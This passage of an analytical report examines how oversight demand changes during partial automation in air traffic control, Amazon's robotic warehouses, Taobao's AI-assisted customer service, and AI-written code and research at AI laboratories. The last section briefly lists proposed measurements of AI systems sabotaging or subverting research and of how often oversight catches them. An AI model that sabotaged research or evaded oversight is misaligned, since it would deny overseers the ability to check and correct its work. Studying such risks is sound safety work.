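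The study is weaker evidence about oversight. The same controllers rated mixed traffic less safe than fully managed traffic, and they found it more complex as autonomous aircraft were added. Conflicts that pilots had left unresolved until three minutes before a loss of separation rose from 28 to 54 and then 88, mostly because the staff simulating the aircraft each handled several and could not keep up. There were 3, 4, 5 and 7 separation errors in the four conditions. Lee and colleagues caution against generalising from these errors because each had its own circumstances.

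The controllers' workload stayed low partly because the display showed them little about the autonomous aircraft. They worried that this would leave them unprepared for an emergency, which is the difficulty Bainbridge described in control rooms. Showing them more would have helped them oversee the aircraft but increased their workload. Pilots took over the work of avoiding conflicts, and the number they had to solve per autonomous aircraft nearly doubled between the second condition and the fourth.

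### When the mix matters

How workload changes with the share of automated aircraft seems to depend on who is responsible for them. Kopardekar's team review an experiment by Corker and colleagues in which controllers remained responsible for aircraft that chose their own routes. Workload was highest when 80% of the aircraft were free to manoeuvre, the largest share tested, because controllers had to guess what each one would do. This suggests that full automation could be the hardest case if people must answer for machines they can't predict, since workload neither peaked at a middle share nor fell steadily as the share grew.

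In Forest and Hansman's study of ocean crossings, also described in the NASA review, controllers reported the most difficulty, and most often lost track of the situation, when half the aircraft were equipped. An aircraft's equipment affected how often its position was updated and how far it had to stay from others. A plausible explanation is that controllers had to remember which separation standard applied to each pair of aircraft, and at 50% neither standard could serve as the default. In a follow-up, Pina and Hansman found that controllers saw nonexistent conflicts when 20% to 60% of aircraft were equipped, but this simple simulation had only ten aircraft.

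Controllers' workload depended on the number of unequipped aircraft when someone or something else reliably separated the others. When one person had to apply two sets of rules, it depended on the mix of equipped and unequipped aircraft. The red and green zones in Paris also put two sets of rules in one place. The same reasoning suggests that an uncrewed aircraft whose remote pilot relies on the controller would add to the workload much as an unequipped crewed aircraft does. This is a guess, because none of the experiments described here included uncrewed aircraft.

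Later NASA work does not settle whether mixed traffic is harder to oversee than fully automated traffic. Gomez (2013) describes a simulation of four successive stages of automation and reports that the level of automation had an unexpected effect in the third stage. The tools, the share of equipped aircraft and the data links all changed between stages, so the effect can't be attributed to the mix of equipped and unequipped aircraft alone. For highly automated operations, Prevot and colleagues (2011) concluded that automated separation, with further refinements, could be an effective and acceptable way to handle very high traffic.

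Separation was automated mainly to handle more traffic, and traffic growth can make controllers' workload peak partway through the transition even if the mix of aircraft alone would not. Suppose that an equipped aircraft takes a sixth as much of a controller's capacity as an unequipped one, and that traffic grows linearly with the automated share, reaching three times its starting level at full automation. The workload is then proportional to (1 + 2p)(1 − 5p/6), where p is the automated share. It peaks at 20% above its starting level when 35% of aircraft are equipped, and falls to half the starting level at full automation. If traffic only doubled, the peak would be less than 1% above the starting level.

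## Warehouses where people and robots work together

A warehouse company, like a metro operator, controls both the people and the machines, and it can also choose how far apart to keep them. Some warehouses fence off their robots, others let robots and people share the aisles, and some designs leave hardly anyone on the floor. Unlike roads and metros, Amazon's warehouses have several years of injury records from dozens of sites, some with robots and some without. These records show which hazards grew and which shrank when robots took over part of the work, though injuries don't measure oversight, because even a careful supervisor can't prevent every strain.

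### Robots behind a fence

Amazon bought the robot maker Kiva in 2012, and many of its warehouses now use Kiva's layout. Robots carry shelves of goods across a closed-off floor to people at fixed stations, who take items off the shelves or put new ones on. Fleet software directs the robots, so nobody has to track each one. *Human Intention Recognition for Human Aware Planning in Integrated Warehouse Systems* (2020) puts such fleets at 50 to 800 robots.

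People sometimes have to enter the robots' area. In the system that paper models, a robot stops if it gets too close to a worker, and the software has to plan the other robots' routes around that person. The simulated workers can also leave their planned routes, so the software can't rely on those routes to predict where they will go.

A fence between people and robots is an extreme form of the clustering that Lyu and colleagues modelled in road traffic. It prevents most meetings between the two groups, whatever the share of robots. The remaining meetings happen when someone enters the robots' area, or at the stations, where the robot stands still while the person works.

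Software also monitors the people at the stations. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of four American labour unions, reports in *Primed for Pain* (2021) that a timer starts whenever an Amazon worker picks or stows an item. If the next item takes too long, the system logs the gap as "time off task" and alerts managers.

### Robots in the aisles

Other robots drive through the same aisles as the pickers, the workers who collect items for orders. *Unfulfilled* (Kowalski, 2025) describes robots that follow one worker and robots that carry goods from one worker to the next. In the warehouses that inspired *CARVS* (2026), a paper on planning robots' routes, people do the picking because robotic grippers can't handle every product reliably. The robots carry plastic boxes and report their positions to a central planner.

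People can walk into these aisles freely, so safety depends on each robot's sensors. *CARVS* treats collisions with people as negligible, because the robots reliably avoid people and a worker can step through the gap between a robot and the shelves. The paper supports this modelling assumption with a description of the site, not an accident rate.

Some newer robots also pick items themselves. Kauke (2023) points out in *Ein Untersuchungsmodell zur Einflussanalyse relevanter Planungsprobleme in hybriden Kommissioniersystemen* that people can keep such a warehouse running if the robots fail. The robotaxis that stopped in Wuhan had no comparable backup.

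People can take over from robots only if they know how to do the work without them. At the retailer Kowalski studied, new pickers could start working with robots after an hour of instruction, compared with several weeks for older methods. They no longer had to learn where items were. If all the staff had learned this way, a warehouse might have enough people to take over in a breakdown but few who could find the goods. Bainbridge had the same concern about operators who had never run their plant by hand.

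### Nearly unstaffed warehouses

According to Kowalski, the industry accepts that fully automated "lights out" warehouses are not close. Partial versions exist, such as storage systems in which a few cranes fetch all the goods. Winkelhaus, Zhang and colleagues note in *Hybrid order picking* (2022) that if one crane fails, part of the stock can become unreachable.

Winkelhaus and colleagues also describe a design by Verbeet and colleagues in which robots do all the picking and call a person when they fail to grasp something. Each intervention adds to a database that helps the robots learn. This should reduce interventions per item, but Winkelhaus and colleagues expect the total to rise as the robots pick more items. The person's job resembles that of a robotaxi company's remote assistant, except that it may involve walking up to a machine that has just failed.

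### Blocking when people and robots pick together

Winkelhaus and colleagues simulated eight-hour shifts in a warehouse with ten aisles, each open to at most two pickers at a time. A person walks at 1 metre per second and takes 12 seconds to retrieve an item from a convenient shelf. A robot moves at 0.8 metres per second and takes 20 seconds. If a person and a robot meet head-on in the same lane, the robot usually moves over.

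An all-human team of 30 pickers waited outside full aisles for an average of 4.80 seconds per item, compared with 6.65 seconds for an all-robot team of the same size. When orders were spread more evenly across products, the waits fell to 3.66 and 4.90 seconds. Robots wait longer per item because they are slower and occupy an aisle for longer. They are also slower at everything else, so waiting doesn't take up a larger part of their shift.

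The study shows that the division of work between people and robots matters. In one set of simulations, some products scattered through the warehouse were unsuitable for robots. When people picked only those products, people and robots blocked each other more often. In every case tested, at least one of two alternatives was cheaper: an all-human team, or a mixed team in which people also picked the most popular products. The study doesn't report waiting times for mixed teams with different shares of robots, so it can't show whether blocking peaks partway through automation.

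Giving people only the leftover tasks, which Bainbridge said designers tend to do, made poor use of the aisles in this simulation. With a better division of work, mixed teams cost less per item than people or robots alone, but only for some settings and levels of output.

An earlier simulation by Kauke, Sailer and Fottner, which Winkelhaus and colleagues review, found that as the numbers of people and robots grew, encounters increased and each picker completed fewer orders. As in the NASA experiment that added equipped aircraft to a sector, the cause may be crowding rather than the mix.

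The simulated pickers follow fixed rules about who gives way, so none of these encounters requires a supervisor. Winkelhaus and colleagues also assumed in their main simulations that robots make no picking mistakes. Blocking therefore measures delay and is a poor guide to how much human attention a mixed warehouse needs.

### Injury rates at Amazon's robotic sites

In 2020, the news organisation Reveal published an analysis of internal records from more than 150 Amazon warehouses. Marketplace's *Amazon automation could be making some warehouse jobs more dangerous* (2020) reports that the analysis found serious injuries were over 50% more common at sites with robots between 2016 and 2019. Amazon disputed Reveal's definition of a serious injury and said the recovery time it grants inflated the numbers, according to Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses*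 (2020).

The Strategic Organizing Center reached a similar result from records that Amazon files with the federal workplace safety regulator. It compared only warehouses for small and medium-sized goods, 46 with robots and 20 without. In 2019, sites with robots had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 full-time workers, more than 54% higher than the 5.1 at sites without them. These rates are not adjusted for a site's age or how busy it was.

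Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, found that robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. They attribute at least part of the rise in non-severe injuries to the faster pace of work at robotic sites. An earlier version of the paper describes the data as annual records from 141 Amazon fulfilment centres between 2016 and 2020.

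The disagreement comes partly from definitions. The unions counted an injury as serious if the worker missed work or moved to lighter duties, while Burtch and colleagues counted it as severe only if the worker missed work. If a worker strains a shoulder and spends two weeks on light duty, the injury is therefore serious in the union report but not severe in the later study.

The union report also gives separate rates, per 100 full-time workers, for the two kinds of serious injury. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for robotic sites and the second is for the other sites.

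| Year | Missed work | Light duty | Total serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 6.1 / 4.0 | 1.5 / 1.0 | 7.6 / 5.0 |
| 2018 | 6.4 / 3.7 | 1.5 / 1.5 | 7.9 / 5.2 |
| 2019 | 4.6 / 3.7 | 3.3 / 1.4 | 7.9 / 5.1 |
| 2020 | 1.7 / 2.3 | 3.8 / 2.5 | 5.5 / 4.8 |

Between 2018 and 2019, injuries with missed work at robotic sites fell by 1.8 per 100 workers, and injuries with light duty rose by 1.8. Both rates hardly changed at the other sites. We would expect this if Amazon had started giving light duty to workers who would previously have stayed at home, and the Strategic Organizing Center notes that the company was introducing a light-duty programme around this time. Some of the fall in severe injuries that Burtch's team found could therefore reflect a change in how Amazon handled injured workers rather than in how badly they were hurt.

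Different definitions can't fully explain the disagreement, because in the union report injuries that led to missed work were also more common at robotic sites until 2020. The rest must come from which warehouses each study compared or how it adjusted the figures. The union report left out warehouses for bulky goods, which are less likely to have robots. If the later study included them, heavier lifting could have raised the rate of severe injuries at its non-robotic sites.

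### Evidence from busy periods

Burtch and colleagues also tested whether the extra injuries were the kind that fast, repetitive work would cause. They compared sprains and strains with injuries such as cuts and fractures at robotic and conventional sites, both in ordinary periods and in busy ones such as Amazon's Prime Day sale.

Suppose sprains and strains rise by 30 at robotic sites in busy periods while other injuries rise by 10, a difference of 20. If the same difference at conventional sites is 5, the method attributes the remaining 15 to the combination of robots and busy periods. Anything that raises all injuries equally at robotic sites, such as more careful record-keeping, cancels out. The actual study found that sprains and strains rose more at robotic sites. The light-duty programme is less of a problem for this result because it depends on the type of injury, not on whether the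 worker stayed at home.

Injury data from the pandemic also suggest that the pace of work matters. In March 2020, Amazon stopped disciplining workers for low productivity, and it did not bring in a revised system until October. Amazon kept using its robots, but the gap in serious injuries between robotic and other sites shrank from about 55% in 2019 to about 15% in 2020. Many other things changed in warehouses that year, so the suspension may not be the only cause.

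### Amazon's case for robots

Amazon has more than a million warehouse robots and over 1.5 million employees, according to IT之家's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026). The company says that robots spare people dangerous tasks such as moving heavy loads and reaching high shelves. Burtch and colleagues found a lower rate of severe injuries, which supports this claim.

Eric Frumin, the union coalition's health and safety director, told Retail Brew (*Amazon says new robots will improve safety*, 2023) that Amazon had made similar promises about the Kiva robots. Amazon replied that it tests technology properly before introducing it.

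The injury comparisons may not describe today's robots because they all end by 2020. Amazon reported only about 350,000 mobile robots in 2021, and designs also change quickly. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, a system of several robotic arms, as a way to make work safer, but Amazon had stopped using it by February 2026. Press coverage in October 2026, including International Business Times UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026), still relied on the 77% figure.

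### How robots change the pace of work

Anway, a Harvard law student writing on a labour law blog, describes how Candace Dixon put goods onto racks at an Amazon station. When a rack was full, she pressed a button. One robot took the rack away and another brought the next. Her quota was an item every 11 seconds. After two months and nearly 100,000 items, she had bulging discs and chronic back pain.

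Without robots, Amazon's workers often walk 10 to 20 miles a day. The walking is tiring, but it gives them a pause between lifts. Robots remove the walk, so workers repeat the same few movements all day. Anway reports that typical targets rose from about 100 items an hour to between 300 and 400. Burtch's team analysed online posts in which workers described robotic sites as less physically exhausting but more repetitive, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer*. Some reported burnout and others said they "zone out".

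Robots only partly set the pace of work. At the retailer Kowalski studied, workers start and stop the robot but have to wait for it before beginning the next task. Managers set the quotas and decide what happens to people who miss them. Leif Jentoft, a co-founder of a company that makes robotic picking arms, told Supply Chain Dive that the pressure comes from customers' demand for fast delivery, and that robots can meet this demand without putting the pressure on workers. The smaller injury gap in 2020 fits the view that quotas matter at least as much as the robots.

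Total injuries can fall even when each worker's risk rises. If robots double what each person can do, half as many people can fill the same orders. At the 2019 rates, filling those orders would then cause 23% fewer serious injuries. But Amazon's workforce grew, from about 209,000 people in 2017 to 582,000 in 2020 at the sites in its injury reports.

### Two kinds of hazard to watch

A supervisor in a partly automated warehouse has to watch for robots that stop or behave dangerously and for people whose work is injuring them. A stopped robot is easy to notice, especially if it continuously reports its position. Physical strain on workers builds up over weeks, and software that tracks items per hour and time off task can identify slow workers without detecting that strain. A worker who fears discipline for being slow also has a reason to hide an injury.

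Kowalski provides indirect evidence about supervision from a survey of 1,506 workers at 16 warehouses owned by one American retailer. The warehouses handled the same products, but some used robots, some used conveyor belts and some used hand-pulled carts. Workers at robotic sites reported less support from their supervisors and less control over their tasks than workers at cart sites did. Among those who worked directly with robots, people confined to stations reported less support than people who moved around with robots in the aisles.

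If workers feel unsupported, supervisors may hear about injuries later. The survey didn't test this or measure how closely supervisors watched the robots. Sites with conveyors didn't differ significantly from sites with robots, so the problem may come from automated handling in general rather than from mobile robots.

Having two kinds of hazard doesn't by itself make a warehouse hardest to oversee midway through automation. Suppose an all-human warehouse needs an amount of attention s to protect its workers, and a fully automated one needs an amount r to deal with its robots. If a share p of the work is automated, and the attention each group needs is proportional to the work it does, the total attention needed is s(1−p) + rp. As p rises, this total changes in a straight line from s to r, with no peak in between.

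A peak can appear if robots make each remaining person's work more hazardous. If the attention each person needs grows in proportion to 1 + kp, total demand becomes

s(1−p)(1+kp) + rp.

This peaks between 0 and 1 only if r and s differ by less than ks. According to Winkelhaus and colleagues, travelling can take up half of order-picking time, so a warehouse where robots do the travelling might be about 50% automated. If the attention workers need rises in line with the 2019 difference in serious injuries, about 55%, then k is 1.1. If r and s are equal, demand peaks at 50% automation, about 27% above its level with no automation or full automation. If full automation needed no attention at all, the peak would be less than 1% above the all-human level.

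Amazon's injury records are a rough guide to k but contain no information about r. The injury studies compare robotic sites with more manual ones, and even the most automated warehouses in Kowalski's survey depended on human pickers. Measuring r would require records of how often people have to step in at a nearly unstaffed warehouse and how long each intervention takes.

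## Taobao's customer service, shared by AI and human workers

An experiment in Taobao's customer service recorded how often people had to step in for an AI system. Taobao is an online marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, and in 2024 about 38,000 remote gig workers answered its customers' questions. That August, Alibaba assigned some of them to supervise an AI and left others to work as before. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed the results in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. Because Alibaba chose the supervisors at random, the experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison between robotic and conventional warehouses.

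### How workers supervised the AI

Alibaba developed the AI around a large language model in May 2024. It identified a customer's problem from order records and earlier chats, asked follow-up questions and proposed a solution from the same standard procedures human workers follow. Alibaba let it handle only chats about routine problems, which made up 5.8% of all chats. More than half of these problems concerned payments.

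Of the 647 workers in the experiment, 302 supervised the AI on eligible chats and handled the rest themselves. The other 345 handled every chat without the AI. The trial ran from 15 to 31 August, and the data cover 680,676 chats from the trial and the two weeks before it. Wang and colleagues compared how each group's results changed once the trial began, so any fixed difference between the groups cancels out.

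Workers had about three chats open at once, and a chat handled by the AI counted as one of them. They could watch the AI on a dedicated screen and take over at any point. Two programs monitored each of the AI's chats, one for signs of frustration and the other for requests beyond the AI's abilities. If either detected a problem, it passed the chat to the worker, who finished it. Handing a case from an automated system to a person is called escalation.

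### Effects on speed and ratings

Eligible chats became 16.8% shorter, but customers rated them 0.412 points lower on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back about the same problem within a week did not change significantly, so the AI and its supervisors seem to have solved about as many problems as human workers had on their own. However, a check using hourly instead of daily averages found that this share rose by 2.5 percentage points.

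The ineligible chats, which people handled from start to finish, became 1.8% shorter, and their ratings rose by 0.091 points. Supervisors switched away from these chats less often and spent about six fewer seconds on other things during each one, from an average of more than 200 seconds. Wang and colleagues infer that the AI freed some of their attention for work that needed human judgment. The pay rules may also have contributed, because workers earned a quality bonus on ineligible chats but were paid for eligible ones only by the number of chats.

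Across both kinds of chat, duration fell by 3.2%, and neither ratings nor repeat contacts changed significantly.

The number of exchanges between customer and worker is a better measure of oversight demand than a chat's duration, since the worker can attend to someone else while the AI talks. The paper's figures imply about 3.5 such exchanges per supervised chat, counting chats in which the worker never took over, compared with 7.2 exchanges in an average Taobao chat. This suggests that workers put less effort into supervised chats, although the count leaves out the time they spend watching, and routine chats may have needed fewer exchanges anyway.

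### How the supervised chats ended

Wang and colleagues sorted 11,069 supervised chats by whether someone took over and why. They paired each one with a chat handled by a worker without the AI, matching on the type of problem, the mood and urgency of the customer's first message, and the records of the customer and the worker. The table shows how the supervised chats differed from their matches.

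| How the chat ended | Share of chats | Duration | Rating | Repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | +19.1% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | +40.8% | −0.928 | +6.0 points |
| Early takeover by the worker | 12.3% | +9.5% | −0.524 | −3.2 points (weak evidence) |
| No takeover | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.858 | No significant change |

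The paper takes its percentage changes in duration directly from a logarithmic scale, which is accurate only for small changes. With an exact conversion, emotional escalations lasted about 50% longer than their matches, and chats without a takeover were about 48% shorter.

In a technical escalation, the customer asked for something the AI couldn't do. The worker took longer but maintained the quality of service. Emotional escalations, which the program triggered when a customer became frustrated or began to doubt the service, had the worst results on every measure.

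However, emotional escalations were rare. When each rating change is weighted by its share of chats, they account for about a fifth of the total fall in ratings, while chats without a takeover account for about two-thirds. In those chats, the programs had detected no reason for a takeover and the worker had seen none. Since repeat contacts did not rise, Wang and colleagues suggest that customers disliked how the AI communicated, not its solutions. A system that escalates only visible failures won't correct this kind of dissatisfaction, and Waymo's remote assistance has the same limit.

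The comparison between types of escalation is weaker evidence than the main experiment. Alibaba assigned workers at random, but it didn't randomize which customers became frustrated. Someone who loses patience with an AI might also have lost patience with a person, and matching on the first message can't fully account for that. The fall of 0.928 points therefore probably overstates the harm done by the AI and the late handover. The estimate also comes from only 446 ratings, because most customers don't leave one.

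### Why late handovers fail

Emotional escalations tended to come late in a chat, when the customer was already annoyed. Judging by the averages, the AI and the customer had gone through roughly seven exchanges by then, compared with about three before a technical escalation and between three and four before an early takeover. The worker had to solve the original problem and also deal with the customer's annoyance at the AI's failed attempt.

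Workers also seem to have tried less hard after emotional escalations. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after technical escalations, and replied slightly more slowly. A language model that scored the transcripts judged workers proactive in 44% of emotional escalations and about 57% of other handovers. Workers also asked fewer useful questions and offered less specific solutions after emotional escalations, but showed about as much empathy. Wang and colleagues interpret the slower replies as a sign of disengagement rather than greater care, because the workers also wrote less.

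They attribute the difference to learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they believe effort won't help. Each supervisor dealt with only about three emotional escalations during the trial, so any such belief probably came mostly from earlier experience with angry customers. Pay doesn't explain the difference, since workers earned the same for every supervised chat. But some of the difference may have causes other than effort. Workers have less to ask a customer who has already answered the AI's questions, and an angry customer may leave before the worker can offer much.

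Early takeovers suggest that better timing would help. When workers stepped in before either program did, they put in about as much effort as after technical escalations, and ratings fell less than in emotional escalations. But workers chose which chats to take over, and may have picked the ones they could still save.

Earlier handovers would also increase the demand for oversight, because a more sensitive frustration detector would interrupt some chats that the AI would have finished by itself. The cautious rule for calling a supervisor to a merging car involves the same trade-off.

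### Specialised or combined roles

The supervisors in the experiment both watched the AI and served their own customers. Wang and colleagues discuss an alternative in which specialists only supervise. Specialists might notice frustration sooner and be more willing to step in. But they would lose touch with ordinary customer problems and spend their days with people the AI had already disappointed. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, says in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that such workers would need extra training, incentives and recognition.

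By a rough calculation, using specialists to oversee the AI would concentrate the unpleasant work in a few people. The 302 supervisors oversaw about 680 AI chats a day, or just over two each. If those chats lasted as long as the average Taobao chat and each specialist watched three at a time, about four specialists working eight-hour shifts could have covered them. Each specialist would have handled about 14 emotional escalations a day, while a worker in the combined role had about three in 17 days.

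The combined role spreads that burden and, in this experiment, came with better service in the ineligible chats. But a worker busy with another customer may notice trouble late. Alibaba did not test specialists, so the experiment can't show which arrangement is better overall.

### One automated share

Alibaba tested the AI at only one level of automation, which was low. Only 5.8% of chats were eligible, and the AI finished about a third of those alone, so it fully automated about 2% of the work. The experiment shows that mixing AI and human work caused problems, including slow and unsuccessful rescues, but it can't show whether those problems are worst partway through automation.

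If both rating effects stayed the same as the eligible share grew, the gain on ineligible chats would offset the loss on eligible ones until about 18% of chats were eligible. Beyond that, average ratings would be lower than with human workers alone and would keep falling, so service quality would be worst at the end of the transition, when every chat was eligible. But this extrapolates from a single share, and the effects would probably change as the share grew. Workers with more AI chats to supervise might have either more or less attention for their own customers.

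### Results from newer systems

The AI in the experiment dates from 2024, and newer systems do better. The Brazilian bank Nubank asks customers whether they would recommend its service, and scores satisfaction as the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI scored between 1 and 10 points below expert human workers in four of five kinds of support, and 23.6 points below them in the fifth, helping customers with overdue debts.

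Nubank's system for tracking card deliveries addresses late handover. Later versions detect frustration and escalate early, and they can also reissue a card without human help. Over successive versions, the share of customers served without a person rose by 29 percentage points and satisfaction with the AI rose by 37. Several things changed between versions, so the gains can't be credited to early escalation alone.

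Gupta and colleagues warn that a company can improve its AI's satisfaction score by passing difficult cases and frustrated customers to human workers. This may also lower the workers' score. A small gap between the two scores therefore doesn't prove that the AI would do nearly as well as the workers with the same customers.

A later Nubank experiment is harder to explain this way because the AI kept more of the cases. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes a model change that raised the share of sessions completed without a request for human support by 8.8 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction.

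*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised test at the company T-Tech, in which a new AI agent replaced an older rule-based bot in support for a customer referral programme. The share of conversations closed without a human operator rose from 63.3% to 80.8%. Average satisfaction fell from 4.45 to 4.38, but the difference was not statistically significant. Fewer customers came back within two days, and expert reviewers found errors in 9.3% of the new agent's interactions, compared with 25.9% of the old bot's. The test compared two automated systems, each backed by people, so it doesn't show how customers would have rated an all-human service.

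Together, these results suggest that the large fall in Taobao's ratings was due more to an early system than to a lasting problem with mixing people and AI. Handovers remain difficult, though, because people still receive the cases that the AI can't finish.

### What remains when AI takes the easy cases

Suppose a team handles 100 chats, of which 80 are easy and take 5 minutes each, and 20 are hard and take 15. The total is 700 minutes, or 7 minutes per chat. If AI takes over 64 of the easy chats, people are left with 16 easy ones and 20 hard ones. Their total work falls to 380 minutes, but their average chat now takes 10.6 minutes, and 56% of their chats are hard, up from 20%.

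As AI takes over easy chats, a manager looking at the total sees the human workload shrink, while workers find the job getting harder because a larger share of their chats are difficult, even though no individual chat has become more difficult. If AI takes the remaining easy chats, the average rises to 15 minutes per chat and the total falls to 300 minutes.

A company can create an oversight shortfall by cutting staff in proportion to the number of chats. Since 36 out of 100 chats remain, it might keep 36% of its staff, who can provide 252 minutes of work. That is 128 minutes less than the chats require, even though total demand has almost halved. The company would need about 54% of its original staff, and more if workers need breaks between hard cases.

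The example assumes that the AI's chats take no human time. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of teams that use AI, includes the time people spend reviewing the AI's work and repairing errors they missed. In the model, AI can relieve an overloaded team only if reviewing and repairing take less time per task, on average, than doing the task by hand, and if the team uses AI for enough of its tasks. In the example, they would have to average less than 5 minutes per AI chat. If people spent a minute reviewing each of the 64 chats and 15 minutes repairing one in ten, their total work would be 540 minutes, still well below 700.

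T-Tech's results show the same pattern in a real service. Average operator time per conversation, counting those that needed no operator, fell by 34%, from 109.7 to 72.2 seconds. Dividing these averages by the share of conversations that operators handled gives about 299 seconds per handled case before the change and 376 after it, an increase of about 26%. The most likely explanation is that fewer easy cases reached operators, although customers who reached one after the AI had failed to help them could also have taken longer to help.

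The share of conversations a system automates doesn't alone determine how much human time it saves. In an earlier trial, T-Tech also tested a version trained to match the operators' style. It closed 78.6% of conversations without an operator, but cut operator time per customer by only 11%. The version the company chose closed 84.4% and cut operator time by 28.6%.

T-Tech's main test covers a later part of the transition than the Taobao experiment. Total operator time was lower at an automated share of 81% than at 63%, so demand for operators was falling over that range. That demand may have peaked before the share reached 63%, or fallen from the start. Operator time also excludes the time of the experts who review the AI's conversations and the staff who maintain its information.

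### Overload, rehiring and Klarna

Trade reports describe how the harder remaining work affects staff. Tim McDougal, who leads Deloitte's contact centre practice, told Customer Experience Dive that in extreme cases workers get "edge case after edge case after edge case". Other specialists quoted there say workers lose the easy calls that used to give them a rest, and many customers are already frustrated by the time they reach a person. Some companies are considering sending workers an easier call after a difficult one, but this gets harder as AI takes more of the easy calls.

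These accounts are opinions, but the T-Tech figures make them plausible. The Taobao experiment neither confirms nor contradicts them, because its AI removed so little of the work that the average case left to human workers could hardly have changed, and the supervisors still had plenty of ordinary chats.

Reports that companies are rehiring the people they replaced have less support. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, predicted that half of the companies that attributed job cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work by 2027. This forecast doesn't show that companies have already done so, and it applies to a minority of companies. In an October 2025 survey of 321 customer service leaders by Gartner (2025), 55% had kept staffing stable while handling more customers and only 20% had reduced their staff because of AI, so rehiring by half of that 20% would involve about one company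 in ten.

The payment company Klarna is the best-known example of a supposed reversal. Fortune (2024) reported Klarna's claims that its chatbot handled two-thirds of customer service chats, did the work of 700 full-time employees and cut repeat inquiries by 25%. Conversations took two minutes instead of 11. If the chatbot got the easier questions, that comparison exaggerates how much faster it was.

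Klarna later retreated from its plans to replace human agents. Tuck School of Business describes this as scaling down the AI and bringing people back. But ITPro's *‘Digital first, but not digital only’* says the retreat was not a complete reversal, and that Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, expected human service to become a paid luxury while other customers dealt with AI.

Klarna appears to have restored some human service while giving AI more of the total work. Siemiatkowski said on a 2025 earnings call that the chatbot was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, up from 700 at the start of the year, according to Customer Experience Dive. By February 2026, he expected the whole company to shrink from 3,000 employees to fewer than 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs (Fortune, 2026). Klarna could need more human service even as AI does more of the work if the cases left to people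 are harder than it expected. Its published figures cover the chatbot's output and savings, but not how long people spend on those cases.

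## Software and AI research where AI writes and people review

People in customer service take over the cases that AI can't finish, but in software they also have to check the work it does finish. Programmers submit changes to a shared program as pull requests, which a colleague normally reads before the changes merge into the main code. AI now writes most of these changes at some companies, so their software teams are mixed populations that have automated writing much more than checking. AI laboratories have the same imbalance, and the code and experiments their staff check help shape the next AI models.

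### AI's share of the work

Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) says that "leads" means Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. The person can approve the result without understanding it.

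Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of newly merged code in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

By mid-August, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labour in OpenAI's research organisation, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). People still set research priorities, and they intervened at least once in more than half of the successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

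METR, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic between August and October 2026. Globaia reports that METR found AI sped up research mainly by helping researchers, and that AI could not yet make major contributions entirely on its own to the most important parts of model training.

### Effects on demand and capacity

Chan and colleagues describe how automating AI research could raise the demand for oversight. AI systems may make more errors than people, and they produce more code, experiments and decisions to check in the same time. If they also speed up progress, each decision matters more, because a company's decision to develop its next model could lead to a much larger jump in capability than it would today.

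Automation could make people less able to oversee the work at the same time. Companies may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge of the code that comes from working on it. AI's errors may be harder to notice than human ones, and faster progress leaves less time to think about each decision.

Automation can also make oversight easier. More capable systems may make fewer errors than people, and AI can help build better monitoring tools. It can also free researchers from routine work, which gives them more time for oversight. But Chan and colleagues warn that researchers could spend this time making AI more capable, which might increase the demand for oversight again.

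They don't predict which effects will prove stronger. They propose 14 measurements instead, ten of which concern oversight. The table shows six of these.

| Measurement | What it would help to track |
|---|---|
| How often oversight systems catch an AI told to sabotage research | Capacity |
| Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Capacity, and oversight carried out |
| Time researchers spend on checking | Oversight carried out |
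| Defects in AI's work, by the level of review it received | Oversight carried out, and demand |
| AI's attempts to subvert real research | Demand |
| Actions AI may take without human approval | Demand |

Counts of defects and subversion attempts include only the problems someone detects, so a company that checks less carefully could report fewer. The sabotage test avoids this weakness because the testers know how many attempts there were. However, it shows only whether an organisation could catch sabotage, not whether AI systems would attempt it without being told to.

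### Why review becomes the bottleneck

Suppose AI speeds up writing but not review. A change takes four hours to write by hand and one hour to review, and AI writes its share in no human time. Each team member works 40 hours a week and reviews as many changes as they produce.

| Changes written by AI | Changes per person per week | Share of working time on review |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 20% |
| 50% | 13 | 33% |
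| 80% | 22 | 56% |
| 90% | 29 | 71% |
| 100% | 40 | 100% |

Output can rise only fivefold, because someone must still spend an hour reviewing each change. If writing takes w hours and review takes r, output can rise to at most 1 + w/r times its original level. After an eightfold rise, like the one in Anthropic's code, people could give each line the same review as before only if review had previously taken an eighth or less of the total time spent on writing and review.

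In this example, the team spends the most time on review when AI writes everything, so there is no peak partway through the transition. A software team can use the time it saves to produce more changes, whereas the number of cars merging onto a highway depends mostly on how many people want to travel. If AI then halves the review time per change, the team can double its output again and still spend the whole week reviewing. Total demand for review falls only if the team stops expanding its output or lets some changes through without human review.

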